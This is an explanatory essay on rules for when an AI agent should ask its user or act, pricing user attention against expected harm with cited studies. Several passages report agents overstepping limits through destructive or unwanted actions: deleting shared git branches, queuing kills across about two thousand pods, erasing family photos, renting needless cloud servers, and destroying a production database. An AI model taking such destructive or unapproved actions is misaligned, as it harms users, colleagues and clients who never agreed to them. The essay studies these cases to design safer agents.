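# Weighing user attention against harm when an AI agent decides whether to ask or act

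## The choice between asking and acting, and the costs it weighs

An AI agent is a language model with software tools that let it run commands, change files or send messages on a person's behalf. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which leaves things out. When an agent is unsure what its user wants, it can ask, which takes the user's time and attention, or act on its best guess, which risks wasted work and sometimes real damage. An ask-or-act rule determines which it does. Some rules weigh the time and attention a question takes against the expected loss from a wrong guess. Others require the agent to ask whenever it might make certain grave errors, however unlikely those are. The two kinds of rule differ in whether they allow serious damage to be weighed against a user's attention.

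Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's incident log for its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code. The agent listed the remote branches, which are stored on a server that the whole team usually shares. It then constructed a pattern match and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the local branches, which are stored on the programmer's own machine.

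The user could have answered "Just your local branches, or the shared ones too?" in perhaps ten seconds. The cost of asking, c, also includes the time to read the question and return to what they were doing, and any delay while the agent waits. The misreading probability, p, is the chance that the action the agent is about to take is not what the user wants. The loss from error, L, is the rework and harm that the wrong action causes. Rework is time spent undoing and redoing an action that people can repair; here, somebody finds a colleague who still has a copy of each branch and puts it back on the server. Harm is damage that rework does not repair, such as losing a week of code that existed nowhere else. In this case the harm could easily fall on the user's colleagues, who had no part in the conversation.

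Multiplying p by L gives the expected loss, which would be the average loss if the agent took the action many times under the same uncertainty. A 10% chance of a $30 mistake has an expected loss of $3.

The same quantities appear under other names in the research. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice to "clarify or commit" as depending on the ambiguity of the request, the severity of a wrong action and the effort a question takes from the user. Anthropic's reasons for wanting to stop the branch deletion also fit this scheme. The request was vague and the user may have meant something narrower, which raises p, and the action was destructive and irreversible, which raises L. Both matter, because a vague request to list old branches could do no damage, and an exact order to delete one named branch would leave little to ask about.

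The value of p depends on more than how ambiguous the wording is. Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve, from honest mistakes about how far an action reaches, as when an agent takes a shared resource for a test copy. The user would reject the action in either case, so both count towards p, and an agent that looked only for unclear wording would underestimate it.

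### Irreversible errors and catastrophic errors

An error is irreversible if nobody can undo it with reasonable effort or expense, whether or not the result is serious. It is catastrophic if the rule's designer judges its harm to be above a stated limit. An error can have either property without the other, though people often confuse the two.

An email to a customer is irreversible because it can't be unsent, but if it gives the wrong delivery date, the remedy is an apology. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such an email as an example of an irreversible action, and estimates that about 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) appeared to be irreversible. The estimate is rough because a Claude model classified the calls and saw each one in isolation.

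For the opposite case, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company. Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check stopped the commands. Had they run, engineers could presumably have restarted the jobs, so the error was probably reversible. But the wasted computing time and the delay might still have exceeded a harm limit.

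In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) distinguishes irreversible harm from catastrophic harm in risk regulation. For irreversible harm whose size and likelihood are unknown, he recommends paying to keep open the option of preventing it later, and for catastrophic outcomes, he recommends special precaution against the worst case. Measures of agent behaviour tend to combine irreversibility and severity. When Anthropic graded sessions for harm, its scale ran from 0, a fully reversible action in the local workspace, to 10, company-wide and irreversible harm. Such a scale has no good place for a trivial email that cannot be unsent. The distinction matters for deciding when an agent should ask, because a rule that required a question before every irreversible action would interrupt the user over every outgoing message.

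### An agent that tidies a firm's files

The trade-offs are easier to compute with an invented example. An agent tidies a small firm's shared files by renaming documents, sorting them into folders, merging duplicates and deleting what looks obsolete.

| Event | Cost | What the cost consists of |
|---|---|---|
| A question to the user | $1 | One minute of user time, at $1 a minute |
| A small mistake, such as a misfiled report | $5 | Five minutes of rework |
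| A larger mistake, such as two contracts merged into one | $30 | Half an hour of rework |
| Permanent deletion of client records | $200,000 | Almost entirely harm, to the firm and its clients |

These figures are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The first three are all minutes of somebody's working day, so converting them to dollars is harmless. The last is different because part of it is a loss to clients who never dealt with the agent, and it is debatable whether a dollar figure can represent that loss.

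Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) introduces an agent that sorts and renames the files in a folder the user picks. Anthropic promises that the agent will ask before "any significant actions", but warns that there is "always some chance" it will misinterpret an instruction, and that it could delete files as a result.

L can be uncertain as well as p. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* reports the account of Nick Davidov, a developer who asked Cowork to organise a desktop. The agent ran a delete command on what it took for an empty folder and erased 15 years of family photographs. They were not in the computer's trash, but Davidov learned from Apple's support line that iCloud could restore an earlier backup, and he got them back. The harm had looked permanent but turned out to be rework, and the owner of the files did not know which it was until after the event.

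A single action can also go wrong in several ways, and the expected loss adds them up. Suppose that sorting one large folder carries a 10% chance of a $5 mistake, a 2% chance of a $30 mistake and one chance in a million of destroying client records:

0.10 × $5 + 0.02 × $30 + 0.000001 × $200,000 = $0.50 + $0.60 + $0.20 = $1.30

Together, these dangers justify a $1 question if that one question would prevent them all, although none would justify it alone. The agent may also be able to avoid asking by moving doubtful files to a holding folder instead of deleting them. The worst outcome is then a few minutes of rework, so the expected loss is lower.

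### Where the two rules disagree

The single-threshold rule tells the agent to ask when p times L exceeds c, with all costs in one unit. The lexicographic rule tells it first to minimise the chance of catastrophe, and to consider other costs only to break ties. (The name comes from the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter counts only if the first letters match.)

Current research mostly favours some version of the threshold. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a slightly fuller form for an agent that can hand a decision to an expert. The agent should do so when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of the query. This rule allows for an expert who also makes mistakes, whereas comparing p times L with c alone assumes that the user, once asked, will stop a wrong action.

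Suppose the file agent is deciding whether to permanently delete a folder of apparent duplicates. It has checked the contents, but there is still a one-in-a-million chance that the folder holds the only copy of some client records. The expected loss is 20 cents. Under the single-threshold rule, the agent deletes the folder because a question costs five times as much. Under the lexicographic rule, the agent asks if the designer counts the loss of client records as catastrophic. Asking lowers the chance of catastrophe, if only by a millionth, and the rule doesn't weigh the user's minute against that reduction.

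Over a million such deletions, a firm using the threshold should expect to lose client records about once, at a cost of $200,000, and to save its staff a million minutes, or nearly 16,700 hours. Under the lexicographic rule, staff spend all that time to prevent the one loss. This makes the lexicographic rule look wasteful, but the comparison depends on both the $200,000 figure and the one-in-a-million estimate. Someone who thinks $200,000 doesn't capture the harm to the clients has no reason to accept the calculation, and a chance of one in a million is very hard to check. If the true chance were one in ten thousand, the expected loss would be $20 and both rules would tell the agent to ask. At these prices, the rules differ only when the chance of disaster is below one in 200,000, where an agent's estimates are least reliable.

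### Why an exchange rate is hard to avoid

Any rule under which an agent sometimes asks and sometimes acts in effect sets an exchange rate between harm and user attention, such as how many minutes of the user's time it is worth spending to protect one client record. This is true even if the designer never chooses a rate and simply instructs the agent to "ask if unsure".

Suppose the file agent, under that instruction, asks before merging two contracts when the chance of a $30 mistake is 10%, but goes ahead when the chance is 2%. The expected loss from merging without asking is $3 in the first case and 60 cents in the second. Both choices make sense only if a question costs between 60 cents and $3, so the agent's behavior implies a price for the user's attention even though nobody wrote one down.

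Economists have long applied this reasoning to risks to life. People who take a fatal risk for money, or spend money to avoid one, define a trade-off between the two "whether we like it or not", as Ashenfelter (2006) puts it in *Measuring the Value of a Statistical Life*. A single choice gives only a bound on the rate at which they trade money for risk. Governments make such choices too. In 1987 the US government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles an hour. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, estimated that drivers in 21 states that did so saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. A legislature could vote for the change without stating how many hours it thought a life was worth.

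In medicine, the lowest risk at which a patient would accept a procedure implies how much worse he considers a missed disease than an unnecessary procedure. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. At a 20% risk, four men without cancer have the biopsy for every one who has cancer, so a man who is just willing to have it at that risk treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

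Research on agents usually fixes in advance how much a question counts against a correct answer. Dong and colleagues chose to make a correct guess in an animal game worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis worth 10. In one setting they subtract 0.05 points for every question, so a correct answer is worth 20 questions in the game and 200 in diagnosis, and their agent accordingly keeps asking for longer in diagnosis. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that learn a user's preferences, assumes that asking carries a fixed penalty "in the units of the zero-one loss", which counts every error as 1 however much damage it does.

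Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, are more cautious. They define the rate as the task reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost, accept that it differs between users, and report reward and attention separately. Averaged over eight models and four customer-service settings, agents with no limit on questions scored 49.4 out of 100 for reward and 29.5 out of 100 for attention cost. Limits of one to three questions lowered the reward to 44.7 and the attention cost to 13.7. Choosing the unlimited agent therefore means accepting 15.8 more points of attention cost for 4.7 more points of reward, or about 3.4 points of attention cost per point of reward.

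A rate inferred from behaviour may be bad, or even inconsistent. If the file agent asks about a contract when the expected loss is 60 cents, and on the same day deletes a folder without asking when the expected loss is $200, no single price for a question fits both decisions. Inconsistencies like this can't be seen until someone writes the prices down, which is a practical reason to do so.

The inference also doesn't settle whether the two costs are comparable. Philosophers call values incommensurable when they lack a common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes lacking a cardinal scale, which would measure how much better one thing is than another, from lacking an ordinal scale, which would only rank them. A designer can have to choose between protecting a client's records and saving a user's time without a good scale of either kind.

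The lexicographic rule rests on a stronger claim, close to what the philosopher James Griffin called trumping, that even the smallest amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. For the file agent, this means that no number of saved minutes could justify any increase in the chance of losing client records. Applied strictly, the rule would make the agent ask before almost every deletion, since the chance of loss is hardly ever exactly zero. If a question costs one dollar and the designer lets the agent skip it when the chance of loss is one in a billion, the agent acts as if the records were worth at most a billion dollars.

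## Measuring what a question costs the user

In the file example, a question cost $1, the value of a minute of the user's time. Reading and answering a question takes little time and is easy to measure. Regaining concentration and waiting can cost much more. Estimates of how long people need to recover from an interruption range from half a second to an hour.

### Regaining concentration

Laboratory studies mostly measure how long people take to make their first move after returning to a task. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, an interruption slowed the next step of a simple task by 485 to 639 milliseconds, depending on when it came. In *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*, people following a learned procedure took 2.0 seconds to resume after a short interruption and 3.7 seconds after a long one. *Souffleur* (2026) studied a situation closer to work with an agent, in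 which participants were interrupted for 60 to 74 seconds while talking to a voice agent on a phone. Those who returned to the conversation took a median of about 3 seconds to do so, and almost all of them picked up the topic they had left. That median excludes seven participants who ended the conversation instead.

A person can make a quick first move after an interruption without having recovered from it. In *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, people kept track of several moving dots on a screen through interruptions of up to 30 seconds. The longer the interruption, the slower they were to resume and the fewer dots they identified. After a 30-second interruption, they got 2.53 right on average, compared with 2.08 from guessing.

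Delays measured in real workplaces are far longer. Gloria Mark, who studies interruptions at the University of California, Irvine, told Gallup that people resumed 81.9% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. That average is the time until people returned to the task, and they usually worked on about two other tasks in between. Writers often misquote it as the time it takes to refocus. Treating all 23 minutes as time lost to the interruption would count the work on those other tasks as wasted.

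*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Meyer and colleagues in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption during bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture and security tasks. These figures may overstate the time lost to one more question, since many users would not have had an unbroken hour anyway. Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind?*, observed 24 information workers in detail and found that fragmented work was common.

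Measuring time also misses the stress that interruptions cause. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, mostly German students, to play a human resources manager and answer batches of 12 emails. In some batches, a "supervisor" interrupted them about every two minutes by telephone or instant message. Not counting the time spent on the interruptions, participants took 20.3 to 20.6 minutes for a batch with interruptions and 22.8 minutes for one without. When interrupted, they made no more errors, but they wrote slightly less and their stress ratings rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale. The researchers think that people hurried to make up for the time they expected to lose.

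A designer who measured only time on the main task would conclude from this experiment that interruptions help. The experiment also gives little support to the idea that an agent's question disrupts the user less when it concerns the user's own project. Questions about human resources disrupted the email work about as much as questions about hot dogs for the company party.

### Waiting for the agent, and the agent waiting for the user

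For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents every day. The interviewees found it very hard to predict how long an agent would run. One said it could be "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent to catch its mistakes, which often felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and those who did often found it hard to get back to the main task.

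A user who leaves has to keep checking, because the agent may finish, stall or need an answer at any moment. The possibility of a question therefore burdens the user even when the agent never asks one. But a question may add little burden if the user is already watching. Pu and colleagues tried to use the time users spend watching by adding a side panel that shows the decisions the agent is making. In a study with 16 people, users of the panel spent less time away from the task and noticed gaps in their instructions, but they reported a higher mental workload.

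If nobody sees the question for an hour, the task may finish an hour late. This delay is separate from the user's effort, and how much it matters depends on how urgent the task is and whether the agent has anything else to do in the meantime.

### Letting users set the price

Computers interrupted people long before there were AI agents, and researchers at Microsoft were pricing those interruptions by the early 2000s. The method of Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning About Interruption*, starts from the users' own valuations of being interrupted in different states, such as deep concentration or light work. Software then records computer activity, sights and sounds in the office, and the user's online calendar. From examples of these records, a statistical model learns to estimate how likely it is that the user is in each state. The expected cost of interrupting is the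 average of the user's prices, weighted by those probabilities:

expected cost = sum over states of (probability of the state × price of an interruption in that state)

Suppose a user prices an interruption at $4 during deep concentration and 50 cents otherwise, and the model estimates a 30% chance that the user is concentrating deeply. The expected cost of interrupting is 0.3 × $4 + 0.7 × $0.50 = $1.55. The user has to state only a few prices and supply enough examples to train the model, and the software can then estimate the cost of an interruption at any time of day.

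Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, in *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, built an alert system on the same principle. For each incoming message, it estimated how much better it would be for the user to see it now than later, and subtracted the cost of the disruption. The inbox displayed the result in dollars, and messages with a negative value were not worth an interruption. Users started with default prices and could change them with sliders.

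Collecting the examples also interrupts the user. In *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, Kapoor and Horvitz (2008) compared four ways of deciding when to ask 44 of their colleagues whether they were busy. The simplest asked at random moments, four times an hour unless the user changed the rate. The two most elaborate asked only when the expected improvement to the model was worth more than the cost of the interruption. The researchers assumed this cost was $2 if the person was busy and $1 if not, instead of getting the figures from the participants, so the software learned when people were busy but not how much they minded being interrupted.

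### Three cost models from 2026

Recent work on agents has split up the cost of a question in different ways. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, consider one person who supervises several agents, each of which lacks some piece of information. An agent can search existing records for it, ask the person, or carry on with parts of the task that don't depend on it. The aim is to minimise the expected value of

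Σ (wT + sS + kQ) + hH

The sum runs over the tasks. For each task, T is the number of time periods until it is finished, S is the number of searches and Q is the number of questions submitted. H is the total number of answers the person gives. The penalties are w for each period of delay, s for each search, k for each notification and h for each answer.

The notification and the answer have separate penalties because an agent may find the information itself and withdraw its question before the person gets to it, in which case only the notification counts. Delay can easily outweigh both. In a test with agents doing procurement tasks, Wang and colleagues set the penalty at 0.1 for a notification, 0.5 for an answer and 1 for each period of delay. If the person is available in only a quarter of the periods, an answer takes four periods on average. For an agent with nothing else to do, the delay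 adds a penalty of 4, nearly seven times that of the notification and the answer together.

With several agents, a question also delays the others. If two tasks are stuck until the person answers, the second waits longer because of the first. The added loss is the lower of the two tasks' losses per unit of delay, multiplied by the average wait for the person. If those losses are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the average wait is 2 and the added loss is 1 × 2 = 2. A fixed score for each question can't capture this effect. In one of the paper's examples, adding a third task reverses which of the first two questions the person should answer first.

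Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates these delays for each pair of tasks. Over 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order. Little of this reduction comes from accounting for the delay that agents cause each other. A version that weighed searching, asking and working for each task but ignored the other tasks cost only about 1% more. The difference grew to 12% with 48 tasks, so accounting for shared attention matters mainly to someone who runs many agents. All the costs are assumed, and the model omits the loss from a wrong action because its agents never act on a guess.

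Zhang and colleagues, whose tests of limits on questions came up earlier, look instead at the quality of the question. They charge one unit for each question and add up to one unit if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking:

cost of a question = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

A language model judge scores how easy the question is to read (r, from 0 to 20) and how valuable it is (v, from 0 to 10). A question is valuable if the agent needs the answer, can't find it in the conversation or with its tools, and can expect the user to know it. If the file agent's question "Is the March or the April contract the signed one?" scores 18 for readability and 9 for value, it costs 1.2 units. A rambling request to confirm something written in the file name might score 8 for readability and 1 for value, and cost 2.5 units.

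To check the formula, two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations that had equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, 75% of their answers picked the conversation that the formula rated as more burdensome as the more tiring one. The value score alone reached 73.6%, so the rest of the formula added little. The result supports the formula as a measure of how tedious questions are. It doesn't test whether the formula captures lost concentration or delay, because the annotators read transcripts of conversations with simulated users and nobody was interrupted during other work.

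The earlier results were averages over limits of one, two and three questions per task. Separately, these limits reduced the attention cost by 73%, 52% and 36%, and the reward by 7.1, 4.0 and 2.8 points. The agents kept 86% to 94% of their reward, but that range makes the limits look better than they are, because an agent that asks nothing already earns much of the reward. The agents kept 49%, 71% and 80% of the reward that came from asking. Simply telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention cost by only 16%.

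The model of Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, is simpler. It charges for words. The user states how many words they are willing to read in a message from the agent and how many they are willing to write in reply. Messages within these budgets are free. Beyond that the charge rises in a straight line and reaches 1 at twice the budget:

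cost of a message = (words − budget) / budget, or zero if the message is within the budget

With a reading budget of 100 words, a 150-word question carries a penalty of 0.5. Answers to the user's original request are scored from 0 to 1, so this penalty equals half a perfect score. The paper's algorithm asks a question when the expected improvement in the answer's score exceeds such penalties.

Anyone can compute this cost without a judge, and users can understand the budgets they set. But ten questions of 90 words each would exhaust most people, and their measured cost would be zero. The budgets also determine how much the agent asks. With a small language model, raising them from 100 words read and 50 written to 400 and 200 increased the average number of questions from 1.9 to 5.6, while the score for correct answers rose only from 0.537 to 0.553.

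In the annotation study by Zhang and colleagues, the number of words in the questions predicted which of two conversations was more tiring only 56.7% of the time, little better than chance. The researchers had deliberately chosen pairs of similar length, which made it harder to predict tiredness from word count. Still, the result suggests that people mind a pointless question more than a long one.

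### Four ways to set the exchange rate

None of these models gives a dollar value for a unit of attention, which a designer needs to compare a question with a $30 mistake. Wages are the simplest source for that value. Zhang and colleagues paid their annotators $30 an hour, which is 50 cents a minute or about 0.83 cents a second. The table applies this rate to a short question in two situations. The times for reading and answering are assumptions. The 3-second recovery time is typical of the laboratory studies, and the 10-minute recovery time is the low end of the range for bug fixes.

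| Part of the cost | User is doing light work | User is fixing a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Answering | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Regaining concentration | 3 seconds | 600 seconds |
| Total time | 21 seconds | 618 seconds |
| Cost at $30 an hour | 17.5 cents | $5.15 |

The same question costs about 29 times as much in the second case, and almost all of the difference comes from lost concentration. If one question would prevent the file agent's expected loss of $1.30 from sorting the folder, it is worth asking a user who is doing light work but not one who is fixing a bug. The table leaves out delay, which has no fixed price per second. A user can do other things while the agent waits, so the cost of delay depends on how much it matters that the folder is ready by noon.

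An advantage of using wages is that someone has already agreed to them. But they measure what an employer pays for an hour of work, not how much the worker dislikes being interrupted, and they would leave out the extra stress that Mark and colleagues found. There is also no obvious wage to use for someone organising family photographs on a Sunday.

Asking people what they would pay to avoid an interruption can account for stress and irritation as well as time. This approach grew out of the Microsoft work. Its weakness is that people have to name a price for a situation they are not in, and many will probably leave a slider at its default setting.

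Observing how users behave avoids the need to ask them hypothetical questions. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) recorded how 20 people used their computers for two weeks, with email notifications switched off in the second week, to compare how well people kept to their tasks with and without them. A company could run a similar trial with an agent's questions, or record how often users turn them off. Such records are hard to interpret, though, because a user who ignores a question may have been busy, found it pointless, or never seen it.

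The fourth approach is to report the value of a unit of attention at which the decision would change, and let readers compare it with their own. Zhang and colleagues call this the break-even valuation. They calculate it for two policies by dividing the difference in reward by the difference in attention used. Agents with no limit on questions earned 2.8 points more than agents limited to three, and used about 1.6 more units of attention, so the break-even is a little under two points per unit. The limit is better only for readers who would give up more than that to save a unit of attention.

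Readers can turn this into dollars if they know what the task is worth to them. Suppose a unit of attention costs as much as the 17.5-cent question. At two points per unit, the extra questions are worth asking if 100 points, a perfectly completed task, is worth more than $8.75. For the user fixing a bug, the task would have to be worth more than $257.50. Readers can't learn from the break-even value which of these users they are, but they may find it easier to judge whether a task is worth $9 or $250 than to put a price on a minute of their attention. The two-point figure comes from simulated users in customer service, so it may not hold for other work.

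### When costs differ by person and moment

An agent that assumes a question costs every user the same amount will ask some users too rarely and others too often. The average cost for the two users in the table is $2.66. If the expected loss is $1.30, an agent using that average would ask neither, although asking the first would save $1.30 and cost only 17.5 cents. If the expected loss is $4, it would ask both, although asking the second costs $5.15.

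What an agent learns about a user only partly predicts how disruptive a question will be. In the email experiment, people who were more open to experience or had a greater need for structure finished interrupted work faster, but the two traits together explained only 14% of the differences between people. The same person can also be doing light work at nine o'clock and fixing a bug at ten, which is why the Microsoft systems estimated from moment to moment how disruptive an interruption would be.

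An agent that can't tell whether its user is busy may be able to wait for a better time. Horvitz and colleagues describe bounded deferral, in which a device holds a message until a good moment comes or a deadline arrives. Timing seems to matter a great deal, at least for suggestions. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites a 2025 study by Al Awad and colleagues in which programmers accepted 18.6% of an AI system's code suggestions when it adjusted the delay before showing them, compared with 4.9% before the change. Holding back a question protects the user's concentration but delays the answer, so it works best when the agent has something else to do.

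Measuring the burden of each question separately and adding up the results is another simplification. A fifth interruption in an hour may burden users more than the first because they are already under stress, or less because they have no concentration left to break. Zhang and colleagues had annotators compare conversations with different numbers of questions, and the annotators rated the one with more questions as more tiring overall in only 62.5% of answers. Many prompts can also make users less careful about what they approve, which reduces the benefit of asking.

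Pricing questions by wage makes an agent less likely to ask higher-paid users. The 21-second question costs 17.5 cents for an office worker who earns $30 an hour and $1.75 for a lawyer who earns $300. The file agent would therefore ask the office worker about the $1.30 folder but sort it for the lawyer without asking. If the folder holds client records, the clients get less protection because the person in charge of their files is better paid.

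## Comparing lost time with real-world harm

A question mostly takes up the user's time, so it is easiest to weigh against errors that only cause rework. For lost money, injury or exposed secrets, the designer first needs a way to express the harm in minutes or dollars, and some philosophers doubt that one always exists.

### Rework grows with the work built on a mistake

Suppose a user asks the file agent to sort 300 documents "by date". The agent takes this to mean the date of the last edit, but there is a 10% chance that the user means the date of signing. Correcting one document takes six seconds, or 10 cents of the user's time. If the agent has misread the request, the rework costs $1 when the user notices after ten documents and $30 when they notice after all 300.

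The expected loss from misplacing each document is only one cent, so an agent that evaluated each move separately would never ask. But the expected loss from sorting the whole folder is $3, compared with $1 for asking a question. L for an early decision therefore has to include the losses from everything the agent will build on that decision before somebody notices the mistake.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how this kind of waste grows. The researchers took 84 tasks with a piece of information missing from the instructions and ran them more than 6,000 times with four models. In some runs the agent received the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. In others it had full instructions from the start or never got the information. The researchers then counted the actions that the agent took before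 the information arrived and that did not appear in the runs with full instructions.

On simulated office tasks, the share of such wasted actions rose from zero when the information came 10% of the way through the task to 21.7% when it came at 90%. On shorter tasks that mainly involved calling software tools, it rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. On code repairs, where the researchers reported the number of wasted actions instead of the share, it rose from 0.7 to 10.4. The percentages understate the growth, because a late answer also comes after more actions. In an office task of 40 actions, an answer at the halfway point comes after about three wasted actions, and an answer at 90% comes after about eight.

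How quickly an answer lost its value depended on what was missing. On the tool-calling tasks, agents that learned the goal at 10% succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time, almost as often as those with full instructions (80%). At 30% the figure was 50%, and by 70% it was 39%, about the same as for agents that never learned the goal. Information about where to find the data lost its value more slowly. Gulati and colleagues explain the difference by how much of the work depends on each. The goal affects nearly every later action, while the data source affects only some steps, and an agent can often find it by looking around. They put this as an upper bound:

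value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of actions so far that depended on it)

If 60% of the actions so far depended on the missing information, an answer keeps at most 40% of its original value. This limit assumes that the agent can't undo those actions, so it is too low for an agent that can easily start again.

The paper's abstract goes further, stating that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer, but the detailed results show this only in some cases. On code repairs, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, versus 46% for those that never learned it. Most of these figures come from at most a few dozen task-model combinations, so small differences mean little.

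The study also measured the agent's effort, not the user's. A wasted action may cost only a fraction of a cent in computing. Gulati and colleagues call their figures an upper bound because some of the actions they counted as waste were useful exploration. The results are good evidence that errors waste more of the agent's effort as work accumulates, but a designer still has to estimate how many minutes a user would spend repairing each one.

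### Money losses

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a mistake whose cost was almost entirely financial. In May 2026, somebody gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a computer network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, and load balancers to spread traffic between them. It then reapplied its setup template several times, which duplicated the equipment. The hobbyists estimated that one server at $5 a month could have done the job.

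The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged their card $6,531.30. Amazon eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. Nearly all of the bill was rent for machines the job didn't need, and the total depended on how long they ran. Amazon's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, so the loss grew without the operator seeing it, much as rework does. The operator also lost some of the hobbyists' goodwill. They banned the agent and made a rule that only real people could take part.

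At $1 a minute, $1,894 is worth about 32 hours of the user's time. A one-minute question about the size of the servers would have been worth asking if there was more than a one in 1,894 chance that the operator didn't want them. Using the original bill, the threshold is one in 6,531. The agent couldn't have known which bill the operator would end up paying, but it should have asked in either case, because an agent about to rent five large servers for a hobby project can't be that sure of its instructions.

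Dollars measure harm less reliably when a loss is large compared with what the victim owns. Losing $200,000 might give a large company a bad quarter but put a small one out of business. Economists usually account for this by measuring utility, a number for how good an outcome is for someone, which rises more slowly as wealth grows. In one traditional formula, which Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the 18th century, utility is the logarithm of wealth. If the file agent's firm is worth $250,000, this formula makes a one-in-a-million chance of losing $200,000 as bad as losing 40 cents for certain, which is twice the expected loss in dollars. The correction would be negligible for a $30 mistake, but it can change the decision when an error could ruin somebody.

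### The standard gamble

An injury has no set price, so one way to value it is to ask what risk of it someone would accept in exchange for something with a known cost. Health economists use a version of this method, the standard gamble, to measure how bad an illness is. They ask a person to choose between living with the illness for certain and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills. They vary the chance of death until the person finds the two options equally good. Someone who would accept at most a 5% chance of death treats the illness as 5% as bad as dying.

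The same method can measure a harm in minutes of attention. Suppose a user would accept up to a one-in-a-million risk of some injury to avoid answering a one-minute question. For this user, the injury is as bad as losing a million minutes, or about eight years of full-time work. The higher the risk a user would accept, the less lost time the injury is equivalent to.

The calculation relies on an assumption called continuity, one of the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s to derive the theory of expected utility. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity states that there is some probability q, above 0 and below 1, at which this person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability q and C with probability 1 − q. Here A is no question and no harm, B is a one-minute question, and C is the harm. If A costs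 nothing, B costs c and C costs L, indifference means that

c = (1 − q) × L, so L = c / (1 − q)

If c is one minute and the risk, 1 − q, is one in a million, then L is a million minutes. Continuity implies that some such risk exists for every harm, however terrible, but under the lexicographic rule there is no such risk for catastrophes.

People take small risks of death to save time, though few like to say so. They cross busy roads to get to a nearer shop, and drive to places they could reach more safely by train. They may not think about the risk when they do so, but few would change their habits if somebody pointed it out. This is fairly good evidence that most people's preferences about their own safety satisfy continuity, even though many people's first reaction is to side with the lexicographic rule, at least when the harm is death. It is weaker evidence about the risks they would accept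 on behalf of others.

Continuity alone doesn't justify using the same exchange rate between minutes and injury at other probabilities. That also requires independence, the axiom that a preference between two options stays the same when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. Real preferences often violate it. Somebody might accept a one-in-a-million risk of injury to avoid one minute of questions, but refuse a one-in-ten-thousand risk to avoid a thousand minutes. The first choice values the injury at no more than a million minutes and the second at no less than ten million, so no single rate fits both. A designer can average such answers or use the one closest to the risks the agent will face, but either choice is a judgement.

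Another problem with choices outside a survey is that people often don't know the odds. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the blogger alexeyondata describes putting a new website on the same cloud setup as an existing course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude had advised keeping them separate. In February 2026, the agent ran a command that destroyed the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the backup copies the blogger could see. The blogger hadn't realised how large the risk was, so treating the earlier choice as a standard gamble would wrongly suggest that the database was worth very little to its owner. That night, the blogger agreed to pay about 10% more for cloud services to get faster support, and Amazon restored the data 24 hours after the deletion. The decision to pay more is better evidence of what the database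 was worth, because by then the danger was obvious.

Health economists also have a method that avoids probabilities. In a time trade-off, a person says how many years of life they would give up to be free of an illness. Someone who considers eight healthy years as good as ten with severe asthma would give up a fifth of a year of life, or 73 days, to avoid each year of asthma. The answer is in units of time, but losing a minute of life is much worse than spending a minute on an agent's question. The person answering is still alive for that minute, and it may be only slightly worse than the minute they would have had otherwise. A designer who equated the two when comparing harm with questions would greatly overestimate the burden of questions.

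### The official price of a small risk of death

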